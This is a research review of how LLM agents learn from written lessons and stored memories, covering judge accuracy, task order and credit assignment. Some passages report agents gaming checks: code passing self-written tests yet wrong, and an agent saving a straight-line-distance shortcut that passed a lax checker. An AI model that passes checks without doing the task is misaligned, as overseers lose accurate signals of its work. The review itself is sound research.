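In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent retry failed tasks after writing a short note on what had gone wrong. In one task from a text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp but failed to use the lamp. It noted which desk the lamp was on and succeeded on the next try. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks with repeated tries and at most three notes in memory. In programming, the agent wrote its own unit tests and submitted its code once the tests passed. The method raised accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, where 1.4% of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong. On another set, MBPP, 16.3% of the passing solutions were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

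These notes helped only with the task that produced them. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons over to new tasks. Its agent practiced on training tasks, and a stronger model then compared the agent's failures with its successes and edited a list of general rules. The model could add, reword, upvote or downvote a rule, and a rule was deleted when its count reached zero. On new tasks, the agent read the whole list along with its most similar past successes. Its success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require searching Wikipedia, and from 40% to 59% on the household tasks. But when the rule-writing model also read the agent's notes on its failures, the HotpotQA score was only 29%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of the notes contained made-up explanations. Later systems, including Agentic Context Engineering, also keep written advice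 and update it over time.

### Agent Workflow Memory

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built a memory of procedures, called workflows, for agents that use websites. Each workflow has a short description of a goal and a series of steps, each containing a description of the page, the reasoning behind the next action and the action itself. The model that writes the workflows is prompted to cover small sub-tasks that are likely to recur, and to use placeholders instead of details. For example, it might turn a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon into a workflow for searching for a product, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food.

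The agent starts with no workflows and takes the tasks one at a time. After each attempt, an LLM judge decides whether it succeeded. The writing model turns the attempts judged successful into workflows and ignores the rest. The agent reads all the workflows it has collected for the website it is using, so there is no search step. Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and then extended that procedure to look up the place's zip code.

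In this design, the judge does more harm by accepting a failed attempt than by rejecting a successful one. A rejected success leaves the agent without one workflow, which it may well get another chance to learn, whereas it will read the faulty procedure from an accepted failure before every later task on that site. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect workflows can lower performance. On Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with workflows from human examples and 43.6% with workflows from its own attempts. On unfamiliar kinds of website, it got 35.5% right with its own workflows, which were imperfect but came from the right websites, and 32.6% with workflows from human examples on other websites.

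The main test was WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a discussion forum and GitLab, a site for hosting code. A GPT-4 agent using workflows completed 35.5% of the tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written help had scored 23.5%, or 15.0% when limited to the same page format as the new system. In one run on the map tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 40 tasks.

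It is less clear that the written abstraction caused the gain. In a second version, a simple program replaced the writing model. It removed duplicate action sequences and steps that could not run, then stored the rest. This version scored 35.6% on WebArena, so the agent did just as well there with cleaned-up records of past actions as with workflows a language model wrote.

### ReasoningBank

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general advice instead of procedures, and draws it from failures as well as successes. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and one to three sentences of content. The prompt for writing lessons prohibits mentioning particular websites or requests. In one example, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. Using an earlier lesson from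 memory, it went to the full order history and found the right date.

After each attempt, the judge reads the request, the agent's actions, the final page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The judge is the same model as the agent under a different prompt, so this is self-grading and risks inflated grades. The label determines which of two prompts the writing model receives. After a success, the model explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it looks for the cause and writes advice to prevent it, which can produce a spurious lesson if the agent failed by chance. It can write up to three lessons in either case.

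When a new task arrives, a program converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the past request with the closest embedding. It copies the lessons from that one attempt into the agent's instructions. Before each step, the agent must discuss whether to use each lesson. The system adds new lessons without checking them against the old ones, and it never merges or deletes anything.

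Lessons from one past attempt helped the agent more than lessons from several. On WebArena's 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory and 49.7% with lessons from one attempt. Its success rate then fell steadily as it read lessons from more attempts, to 44.4% with four.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site, and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

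| Benchmark and model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | – | 38.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | – | 57.4 |

ReasoningBank improved every score, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it also cut the average number of steps per WebArena task from 9.7 to 8.3. Agent Workflow Memory, which had gained 12 points or more with GPT-4, gained at most 3.6 points in this comparison and lost 0.9 with Claude. Ouyang and colleagues gave every method the same retrieval step, so the comparison does not quite repeat the original experiment.

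The evidence for learning from failures is weaker. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures, a difference of six tasks. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

An extension of ReasoningBank relies less on the judge. The agent attempts each task five times, and the model that writes the lessons compares the attempts to identify which choices led to better results. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's WebArena score from 48.8% to 51.8%, but the repeated attempts take more compute.

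### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

A memory experiment is hard to repeat exactly. If the agent happens to succeed at an early task, it writes a different lesson than if it had failed, and it may read that lesson many times afterwards, so small accidents at the start can lead to quite different memories by the end. Yet most published results come from a single pass through the tasks in the benchmark's order.

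Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated the tests of Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank more thoroughly. They used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, ran each setting three times and tried two shuffled task orders as well as the default one. Besides WebArena, they used VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that require understanding images, and SCUBA, which has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. The average success rates, in percent, were:

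| Benchmark and task order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9 | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
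| SCUBA, default | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

In the default order on WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time. With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value 0.07, so there may be a small real benefit. Results also varied widely between websites. ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on the shopping tasks and lost 4.6 on the map tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues had left out because of problems with the site. Without the map tasks, the overall gain would have been about 2.5 points.

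Shuffling the tasks turned the gain into a loss. Across the two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory on WebArena, and Agent Workflow Memory scored slightly lower. Ye and colleagues point out that the default order tends to run from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences they plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at around 75% and later fell below 40%. This order lets an agent store lessons from its successes before it reaches the hard tasks, but users would not sort their requests this way.

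ReasoningBank was an exception on VisualWebArena, where it did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. The comparison with a no-memory agent may also be flawed. Ye and colleagues use one no-memory score for all three orders, on the grounds that an agent without memory treats each task independently. But some tasks change a website's contents, and if those changes persist, the order could affect even an agent without memory.

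The results also varied more from run to run. Ye and colleagues tested two memory methods on 12 groups of tasks and compared the standard deviation across runs with and without memory. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in five and the same in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. However, a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, and the pattern was weaker with other models. Variation was higher with ReasoningBank in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and in only 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence that results vary by several points is much stronger than the evidence that memory causes the variation.

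Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already good, which is plausible but does not fit all of their results. GPT-OSS-120B solved 40.6% of the WebArena tasks without memory and 40.5% with ReasoningBank when the tasks were in their default order, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash had gained 8.3 points from almost the same starting score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had gained 7.2 points in the original experiment, gained only 2.0 in the new one and lost 1.0 when the tasks were shuffled. The two teams used different sets of tasks and different software to connect the model to the browser, so the starting success rate probably does not fully explain the results.

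The same problem occurs beyond these two methods and beyond websites. Ye and colleagues tried a more flexible system in which an agent reviews each attempt and edits a collection of memory files. On a benchmark of office tasks, such as managing calendars and email, the success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

### Correct rewards, poor lessons

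Ye and colleagues gave the writing model the benchmark's own verdict on each attempt, because they had found LLM judges noisy and did not want that noise to complicate the analysis. The agents therefore got worse under shuffled orders even though their rewards were about as accurate as a web benchmark can provide, so a better judge would not have prevented the loss.

The benchmark's checker made some mistakes. In one task, the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the checker rejected the answer because it was looking for "0". Because of this false failure, the writing model advised the agent to look for purchases under other accounts. Ye and colleagues did not count such cases, but nothing in their results suggests there were enough to explain a loss of 4.5 points.

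Ye and colleagues read the stored lessons and found many that were reasonable in general but useless to this agent. The lessons often recommended an API, an interface through which programs exchange data, although the agent could only operate a browser. Others advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was available, so an agent that followed this advice might wait until its time ran out. The model that wrote the lessons made these mistakes because its prompt never described the agent's environment. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the model lacks information it needs to interpret the attempt.

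Tasks can be underspecified too. One request mentioned jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asked the agent to "show me something that could alleviate the problem". The benchmark expected the agent to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave general medical advice. The verdict of failure was correct, but the writing model concluded that the agent should have asked for more details about the patient's symptoms, which would not have helped it find a mouth guard.

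An agent can learn a bad method even from a task it passes. In one task, an agent had to determine whether the drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University takes less than an hour. The route planner failed to load, so the agent estimated the time from the straight-line distance and answered yes. The checker required only the word "yes", so the answer passed, and the agent saved its workaround as a lesson. In later map tasks it sometimes estimated distances this way instead of using the route planner, and it did so more often in runs where it had saved the lesson early.

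To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the writing model the checker's detailed results, such as which required phrase was missing from an answer, and a record of actions that had failed in the browser. They also changed the prompt to rule out APIs and requests for confirmation. With these changes, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, but stayed about the same in the default order.

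Ye and colleagues calculate that this recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measuring the loss from ReasoningBank's own score in the default order. Measured from the score without memory, the recovery was a little over 40%. The agent still did worse with memory than without it, and by either measure most of the loss remains unexplained. The fix is only partly available outside benchmarks. Any developer can describe the environment and log failed actions, but a checker's detailed results exist only where someone has written a checker.

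### Raw attempts instead of lessons

If a model often misreads past attempts when it writes lessons, the agent can read the attempts themselves instead. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four environments. One environment was a single code repository and another a single database, so what the agent learned on one task often applied to the next. The agent's instructions included full past attempts and feedback from the benchmark's grader. The best policy for choosing which attempts to keep raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4% over five random task orders per environment.

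A gain of 20 points under random orders shows that memory can work without an easy-to-hard sequence. But besides having no written lessons, this test differs from the one by Ye and colleagues in several ways. It used a weaker model and more similar tasks within each environment, and the agent made 16 attempts at a time, which gave it far more experience per task. The best result also came from one of four policies. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with past attempts in view looked up less information, as intended, but also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Adding reinforcement learning on the grader's verdicts partly restored these habits and raised the average to 51.6%.

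Direct comparisons between raw attempts and written lessons have had mixed results. Ye and colleagues tested Synapse, which retrieves whole past attempts, on SCUBA. It solved 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 31.1% for ReasoningBank and 29.7% without memory. In the WebArena experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, however, Synapse gained only 0.9 to 1.6 points, far less than ReasoningBank. Raw attempts avoid errors of interpretation, but they are long, and the agent has to find the useful part itself.

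### How much a judge's errors matter

Outside benchmarks, a memory system usually has to rely on a judge, so developers need to know how accurate the judge must be. Ouyang and colleagues tried to measure this on the 187 shopping tasks, where their real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the benchmark's verdict 72.7% of the time. They then simulated judges of different accuracy by randomly reversing the correct verdict, for example in 10% of cases for a judge that is 90% accurate. Success rates were similar for all accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with a perfect judge. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to noise in its verdicts.

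Memory raised the score on these tasks from 39.0% to 49.7% even with the real judge, which was wrong more than a quarter of the time. In some settings, memory can evidently be useful without a highly accurate judge.

The flat part of the curve is much weaker evidence, because results on these tasks vary so much from run to run. When Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank six times on the same 187 tasks, with correct verdicts and the default order, the best and worst runs were 8.0 points apart and the standard deviation was 2.5 points. If each point on the noise curve comes from one run, as is usual in this field, the difference between two points has a standard deviation of about 3.5, and a real effect would need to be around 7 points to stand out. The runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro varied less, but even their spread would hide an effect of about 3 points. Memory's whole benefit on these tasks was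 10.7 points, so a poor judge could have removed between a third and two thirds of it without the loss showing clearly on the curve. The slightly better result for the perfect judge is just as uncertain.

Task order can matter even more than this. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, ReasoningBank averaged 52.8% on the shopping tasks in the default order and 42.4% in the first shuffled order, using the benchmark's verdicts both times. A noise curve measured in one order may look different in another.

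The simulation also covers only random errors. A real judge tends to make the same mistake about similar attempts, so it would approve the same faulty approach repeatedly. The direction of the errors also matters. A judge that is 73% accurate because it approves nearly everything would fill the memory with recommendations to repeat failures, while an overly strict one would add unnecessary warnings.

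For an agent that succeeds on half its tasks, lowering the judge's accuracy from 90% to 70% triples the share of failures among the attempts the judge accepts, from one in ten to three in ten. If the flat curve is real and this makes no difference, the verdict may not matter much to this method. The model that writes the lessons still receives the whole attempt as input, and it can extract correct facts about a website from a failure labeled a success. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated a judge that is right only half the time, but they claim similar results only for accuracies from 70% to 90%.

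More runs could settle much of this at little cost. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an experiment would need about 11 runs at each of two accuracy levels for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 to run GPT-5-mini without memory once through all 812 WebArena tasks, and they expect memory to add little to the cost. At this price, 22 runs on the shopping tasks would cost less than $150.

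## Delayed and chance outcomes: which decision deserves the credit

An agent can be told correctly whether each attempt succeeded and still learn the wrong lesson, because an outcome doesn't always show whether the decision behind it was good. Suppose the agent can export a file with either of two tools, one that works 85% of the time and one that works 60% of the time. The more reliable tool is the better choice even when it fails. If the agent tries each tool once, the results favor the better tool only 34% of the time. There is a 57% chance that both tools give the same result and a 9% chance that the better one fails while the worse one works.

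People often judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person deciding knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the standard reference is a 1988 paper by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. An agent that draws a lesson from each reward signal risks the same mistake.

Credit is also hard to assign because one verdict covers the whole attempt, which may contain dozens of decisions made after reading several lessons. For an agent with a memory, credit assignment therefore means estimating how much each action and each retrieved lesson contributed to the outcome. That contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the action or lesson, but the agent normally sees only what happened.

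### Spreading one reward over several steps

Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with the discounted return. For step *t* of an attempt that ends at step *T*, the return is

*G*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*r*(*t*+1) + γ²*r*(*t*+2) + … + γ^(*T*−*t*)*r*(*T*)

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent handles a refund in five steps and receives a reward of 1 at the end and nothing before. The returns are:

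| Step | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the customer's record | 1 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Read the refund policy | 1 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Calculate the amount | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Send a confirmation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 1, every step gets the same credit, as in the RLVR training described earlier. With a lower γ, steps closer to the reward get more credit. This limits how much later luck affects an early step's return, but a step's closeness to the reward is weak evidence that it caused the reward. With γ = 0.5, the confirmation message gets 16 times as much credit as choosing the right record among three customers with the same name, even if that choice was the hard part. In the earlier example of a tutoring agent, discounting by half each week would give the first week's exercise 1/2,048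 of the reward from the exam.

Repetition can correct some of this misplaced credit. If the agent sends a confirmation after every attempt, successful or not, the average return for sending one will match the average for that point in the task, so the action's advantage will be about zero. But these averages become reliable only after the agent has faced the same choice many times and sometimes chosen differently.

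### Scoring each step with a model

Another approach is to give each step its own reward. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had an LLM judge read each finished attempt and score every action. For web tasks, the scores run from −3 to +3 and reflect both how useful the action was and how certain the judge is, so a clearly useful click gets +3 and a possibly useful one gets +1. A program converts the scores to discounted returns and stores each step as a state, an action and a return.

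The model's weights stay fixed. At each step of a later attempt, the program retrieves up to ten stored steps from similar situations and averages their returns. It also averages the returns for each action the agent is considering, then subtracts the overall average to estimate that action's advantage. Suppose it finds two earlier clicks on "Marketing" with returns of 3 and 2, and two on "Catalog" with returns of −1 and −2. The overall average is 0.5, so "Marketing" has an advantage of +2 and "Catalog" has one of −2. The program rescales these advantages and adds them to the model's scores for the actions.

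In one case, the agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model initially rated "Catalog" above "Marketing", 0.90 to 0.70. After the adjustment, "Marketing" led 1.40 to 0.40, which was correct because this shop lists its reviews there.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made five attempts in a row at each WebArena task, and the method raised its average success rate from 35.6% to 47.0%. Filling the prompt with transcripts of past attempts raised it to 41.4%, and Agent Workflow Memory raised it to 39.4%. Part of the method's gain came from retrying a task the agent had just attempted. When the agent could use only memories of other tasks, the gain ranged from 1.5 points on GitLab to 18.6 points on the discussion forum. In the text adventure Zork 1, the average score over 50 games rose from 8.5 to 53.0.

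Li and colleagues also report that their memory method beat WebRL, which retrains the model's weights, but their main comparison used a different model for each method. When both used Llama-3.1-70B and the same training tasks, WebRL solved 46.1% of the test tasks and the memory method solved 40.9%. The model alone solved 12.7%, so the memory method achieved most of WebRL's improvement for about $200, compared with $9,900 for WebRL.

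The method assumes that the judge can tell which steps mattered. On web tasks, γ was 0.1, so even if every later step scored the maximum of 3, together they would add about 0.33 to a step's return. Nearly all the credit therefore comes from the judge's score for the step itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that credits the wrong steps may make the agent worse. They prove that the estimated values approach the true ones, but the proof assumes that errors in the stored returns average to zero. A judge that consistently mistakes long runs of tool calls for progress would violate that assumption. The judge has firmer evidence in the text games, because they award points during play.

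### Trying the same task again

Two attempts at the same task provide more evidence about a decision than one attempt does. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into training. The model attempts a task and receives a reward and written feedback from the environment. If the reward is low, the model writes a reflection on what to change and tries again with access to the reflection. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt.

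Training reinforces attempts and reflections according to these rewards. It also teaches the model to reproduce its successful second attempts from the task description alone, which builds the improvement into the weights so that the model no longer needs the reflection. During training, a memory stores reflections that led to a good second attempt, and the model can read them when it writes new ones.

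Two of the test tasks were grid puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The model did not receive the rules, and its only reward was 1 for success at the end. The remaining task was answering HotpotQA questions with a search tool. The final average rewards were:

| Model and task | Ordinary RLVR | Full method | No stored reflections | No written reflections |
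|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The full method beat ordinary RLVR in all six cases, with roughly equal training compute per task. In the last column, the model saw its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no reflection. This raised Qwen's Sokoban score from 0.06 to 0.59, so most of the gain there came from retrying with the first attempt in view. On FrozenLake, the same version did worse than ordinary RLVR. Storing reflections for later tasks made little difference in most cases and slightly lowered Olmo's Sokoban score. Shi and colleagues suspect that the model reused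 inaccurate early reflections, though a difference of 0.04 could also be chance.

This method needs an accurate reward and a task the agent can attempt twice. Chance would weaken it. If a model succeeds by chance on 30% of its attempts, a useless reflection will precede a success 30% of the time and receive full reward. A single lucky success can also put a reflection in the memory.

### A value for each memory, and the memory-reward trap

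Many agents read several memories before a task and need to learn which ones help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, gave every memory a running value. A program first finds memories of similar requests and then ranks them by a mix of similarity and value. After the task, it updates each memory the agent read:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves a memory's value. With α = 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success, then falls to 0.48 after a failure on the next task. The reward comes from the environment, for example from whether a program ran correctly, so the method depends on having a reliable check.

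Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks covering coding, household tasks, operating systems, databases and expert-level exam questions. On the agent's tenth and last pass through the same tasks, its average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for MemP, a memory system without learned values, and 63.1% without memory. On new tasks from four of the benchmarks, with the memory frozen, the rates were 79.4%, 76.6% and 70.9%, respectively. Learned values therefore added about 3 points to the gain from memory alone.

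Random outcomes keep the values fluctuating. If an agent succeeds half the time when it reads a certain memory, a learning rate of α = 0.2 leaves that memory's value with a standard deviation of about 0.17, no matter how often the agent uses it. A smaller α would reduce the fluctuation but slow learning.

Zhang and colleagues found that success rates rose from 21.5% for memories in the lowest range of values to 88.1% for those in the highest, and they take this as evidence that the values identify useful memories. This evidence is weak because the values are averages of past success. A memory that the agent reads only before easy tasks will get a high value even if it contributes nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that credit is ambiguous when the agent reads several memories at once.

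Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, call the worst case of this the memory-reward trap. A memory falls into the trap if it is useless or harmful but looks helpful because the agent happened to read it before successful attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, and reading a note about date formats has no effect on that rate by itself. The program usually retrieves the note along with a good lesson about logging in, and the agent succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The note then appears to add 20 percentage points. Every reward in this example is correct, so a more accurate judge would not help.

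More experience would not help either. If the bias is *b*, the variance of the reward is σ² and the agent has read the memory *n* times, the expected squared error of the memory's estimated success rate is

*b*² + σ²/*n*

For the note about dates, *b* is 0.2 and σ² is 0.16. The typical error is about 0.24 after 10 uses and 0.20 after 1,000. After 1,000 uses, the agent can estimate precisely how often it succeeds when it reads the note, but it still has no estimate of what the note contributes.

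Developers often encourage an agent to try rarely used memories so that every memory gets some feedback. This also makes useless memories more likely to be in use when a task succeeds. Yang and colleagues filled 10% of an initial memory bank with noise and ran ten rounds of operating-system tasks. With MemRL, the noisy entries received an average of 3.7 updates that raised their value. Adding a bonus for rarely used memories increased this average to 7.2, while the final success rate changed little, from 79.2% to 78.4%.

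The paper's own method keeps at most four memories per task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failed attempt with the highest value, and the most recent failure. A new memory replaces an old one of the same kind, so fewer bad entries can accumulate. In the noise test, noisy entries received 2.4 updates that raised their value, and the agent succeeded on 82.0% of tasks. The method's average score across three benchmarks was 75.3%, compared with 72.4% for MemRL and 67.2% without memory.

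This limits the trap but does not remove its cause. A new memory even starts with unearned credit because it inherits the value of the one it replaces, although later rewards gradually correct this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method still gives every retrieved memory the reward for the whole attempt. Measuring what one memory contributed would require pairs of attempts that differ only in whether the agent read it.

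### When the market decides the outcome

Wu, Cai and Wang (2026), in *MemTrial*, made comparisons of this kind for agents that manage investments. Credit is especially hard to assign here because an agent's results in any period depend mostly on what the whole market did. If an agent reads a lesson before prices rise, the lesson gets credit for the rise.

In four sets of tests, the correlation between this ordinary credit and the return on a portfolio that holds every asset in equal amounts, which the researchers used to represent the market, was 0.91 to 0.97. The correlation between ordinary credit and what a lesson had actually contributed was never above 0.11.

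To measure how much each past experience contributes to the result of an investment decision, one agent retrieves four experiences and writes eight drafts of the decision. One draft uses none of the experiences, six use a different pair each, and one uses all four. Each experience therefore appears in half of the drafts, and its contribution is the average result of the drafts with it minus the average result of those without it.

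Suppose the drafts with a certain experience earn 5.2% in a rising month and the drafts without it earn 5.1%. Ordinary credit for the experience is 5.2, but its contribution is the difference between the two groups, 0.1. In a falling month, the drafts with the experience might lose 3.8% and the others 3.9%. Ordinary credit falls to −3.8, but the contribution is still 0.1. Subtracting one group's return from the other's removes the market's movement because all the drafts face the same prices.

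The comparison works because a small investor's trades barely affect prices, so a program can calculate afterwards what the unused drafts would have earned. This is unusual among agents' tasks. For example, nobody can calculate how a customer would have replied to an email that the agent never sent.

Even with this advantage, the measurements were often little help in deciding what to do next. Each date occurs only once, and a language model's drafts vary at random. On PortBench, a benchmark of monthly decisions, the experiences made a detectable difference in only two to four of 56 months, about as many as expected by chance. On InvestorBench, where decisions are daily, they made a detectable difference on about 85% of days, but their past contributions did not predict their later ones, so an agent may correctly learn which experience helped on one day without benefiting from it later.

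Wu and colleagues responded by making the agent test its memory before relying on it. The system combines measurements across dates and similar experiences, then predicts how much each experience will contribute on the next date. It uses these predictions only if it has made at least ten earlier ones and they were significantly better than chance. Otherwise it starts close to the equal-weight portfolio and moves away only as evidence builds that its own drafts do better.

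On PortBench and InvestorBench, this agent's risk-adjusted result was at most 2.2% below the equal-weight portfolio's, while the best competing agent that learned from experience was 15% to 38% below it. Much of this improvement came from not using the memory. The agent can still benefit from memory when it contains something useful: on a partly synthetic benchmark where the researchers had planted experiences of known quality, it did better than 14 other methods. The extra drafts require about eight times as much computation per decision.

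*Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon Web Services, examined what an agent should do with its lessons when conditions keep changing. An agent that keeps every lesson will eventually have many that are out of date or contradict one another. If it instead deletes lessons that fail, it has to relearn them when the old conditions return.

One forecasting agent used 20-day price charts for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to forecast the next five days. It learned from data from 2013 to 2016 and was tested on data from 2017. One model used the market's subsequent movements to assess the agent's reasoning with and without its written rules. A second added these assessments to each rule's permanent record and proposed new rules. A third retired rules that had consistently done harm, but kept their records, and wrote guidance on which rules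 to prefer and when to make no forecast.

The accumulated experience greatly improved forecasts and risk-adjusted returns with this curation, but without it, the same experience made the agent worse than a model with no experience. This is good evidence that collecting more lessons is not enough, but weaker evidence that this form of curation found the right causes, because a language model assigned the credit by reading the agent's reasoning. The test also covered only five companies, whose shares all rose strongly in 2017, so rules that happened to favor predictions of a rise would have looked good.

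### An experiment on lessons from bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used artificial tasks to hold a decision fixed while changing only the luck in its outcome, which is rarely possible in real tasks. Nakayashiki publicly registered the design and planned analysis before running the experiment on October 9, 2026.

Each of the 256 invented situations, or worlds, had a recurring job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log listed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its logged runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Both cost the same, and a person had to redo any failed run by hand.

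For each world, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool and then either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model read this run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's lightly adapted lesson-writing instruction. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first in the next run. The memory item was the lesson, a lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, or an irrelevant fact. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

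In the main test, an agent had chosen the better tool but failed through bad luck. When a new session included the lesson from that failure, the agent chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. It did so in 0.4% of cases when given either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success. All three groups had the same log and the same information about the failure, so the difference came from the memory item. After adjusting for the results that followed a success, the effect was 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 12.6).

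In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse tool in 145 of 240. One more failure should hardly have mattered, because it would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

Switching was not always clearly a mistake, however. In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, the log contained only the counts, so a model might reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken. The effect there was 18.1 points. Only the smaller effect represents clear errors. Still, the lesson contained no new evidence in either case, and models with the irrelevant note almost never switched.

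The lesson also had little effect unless the better tool had just failed. When the same lesson appeared after a successful run of that tool, models chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time.

Good luck did much less harm than bad luck. When the scripted agent had chosen the worse tool and succeeded, models that read the resulting lesson repeated the choice in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% after reading the irrelevant note. Some of the difference may come from ReasoningBank's prompt for failures, which calls for a cause and a remedy and so implies that the agent did something wrong. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

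### Differences between models and two rewordings

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the unlucky failure, with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. The other eight models did so at very different rates. Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the lesson-writing instruction. One added a note asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand. The other used a single neutral instruction after both successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The percentages of worse-tool choices after an unlucky failure were:

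| Model | Original instruction | Added note on decision quality | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
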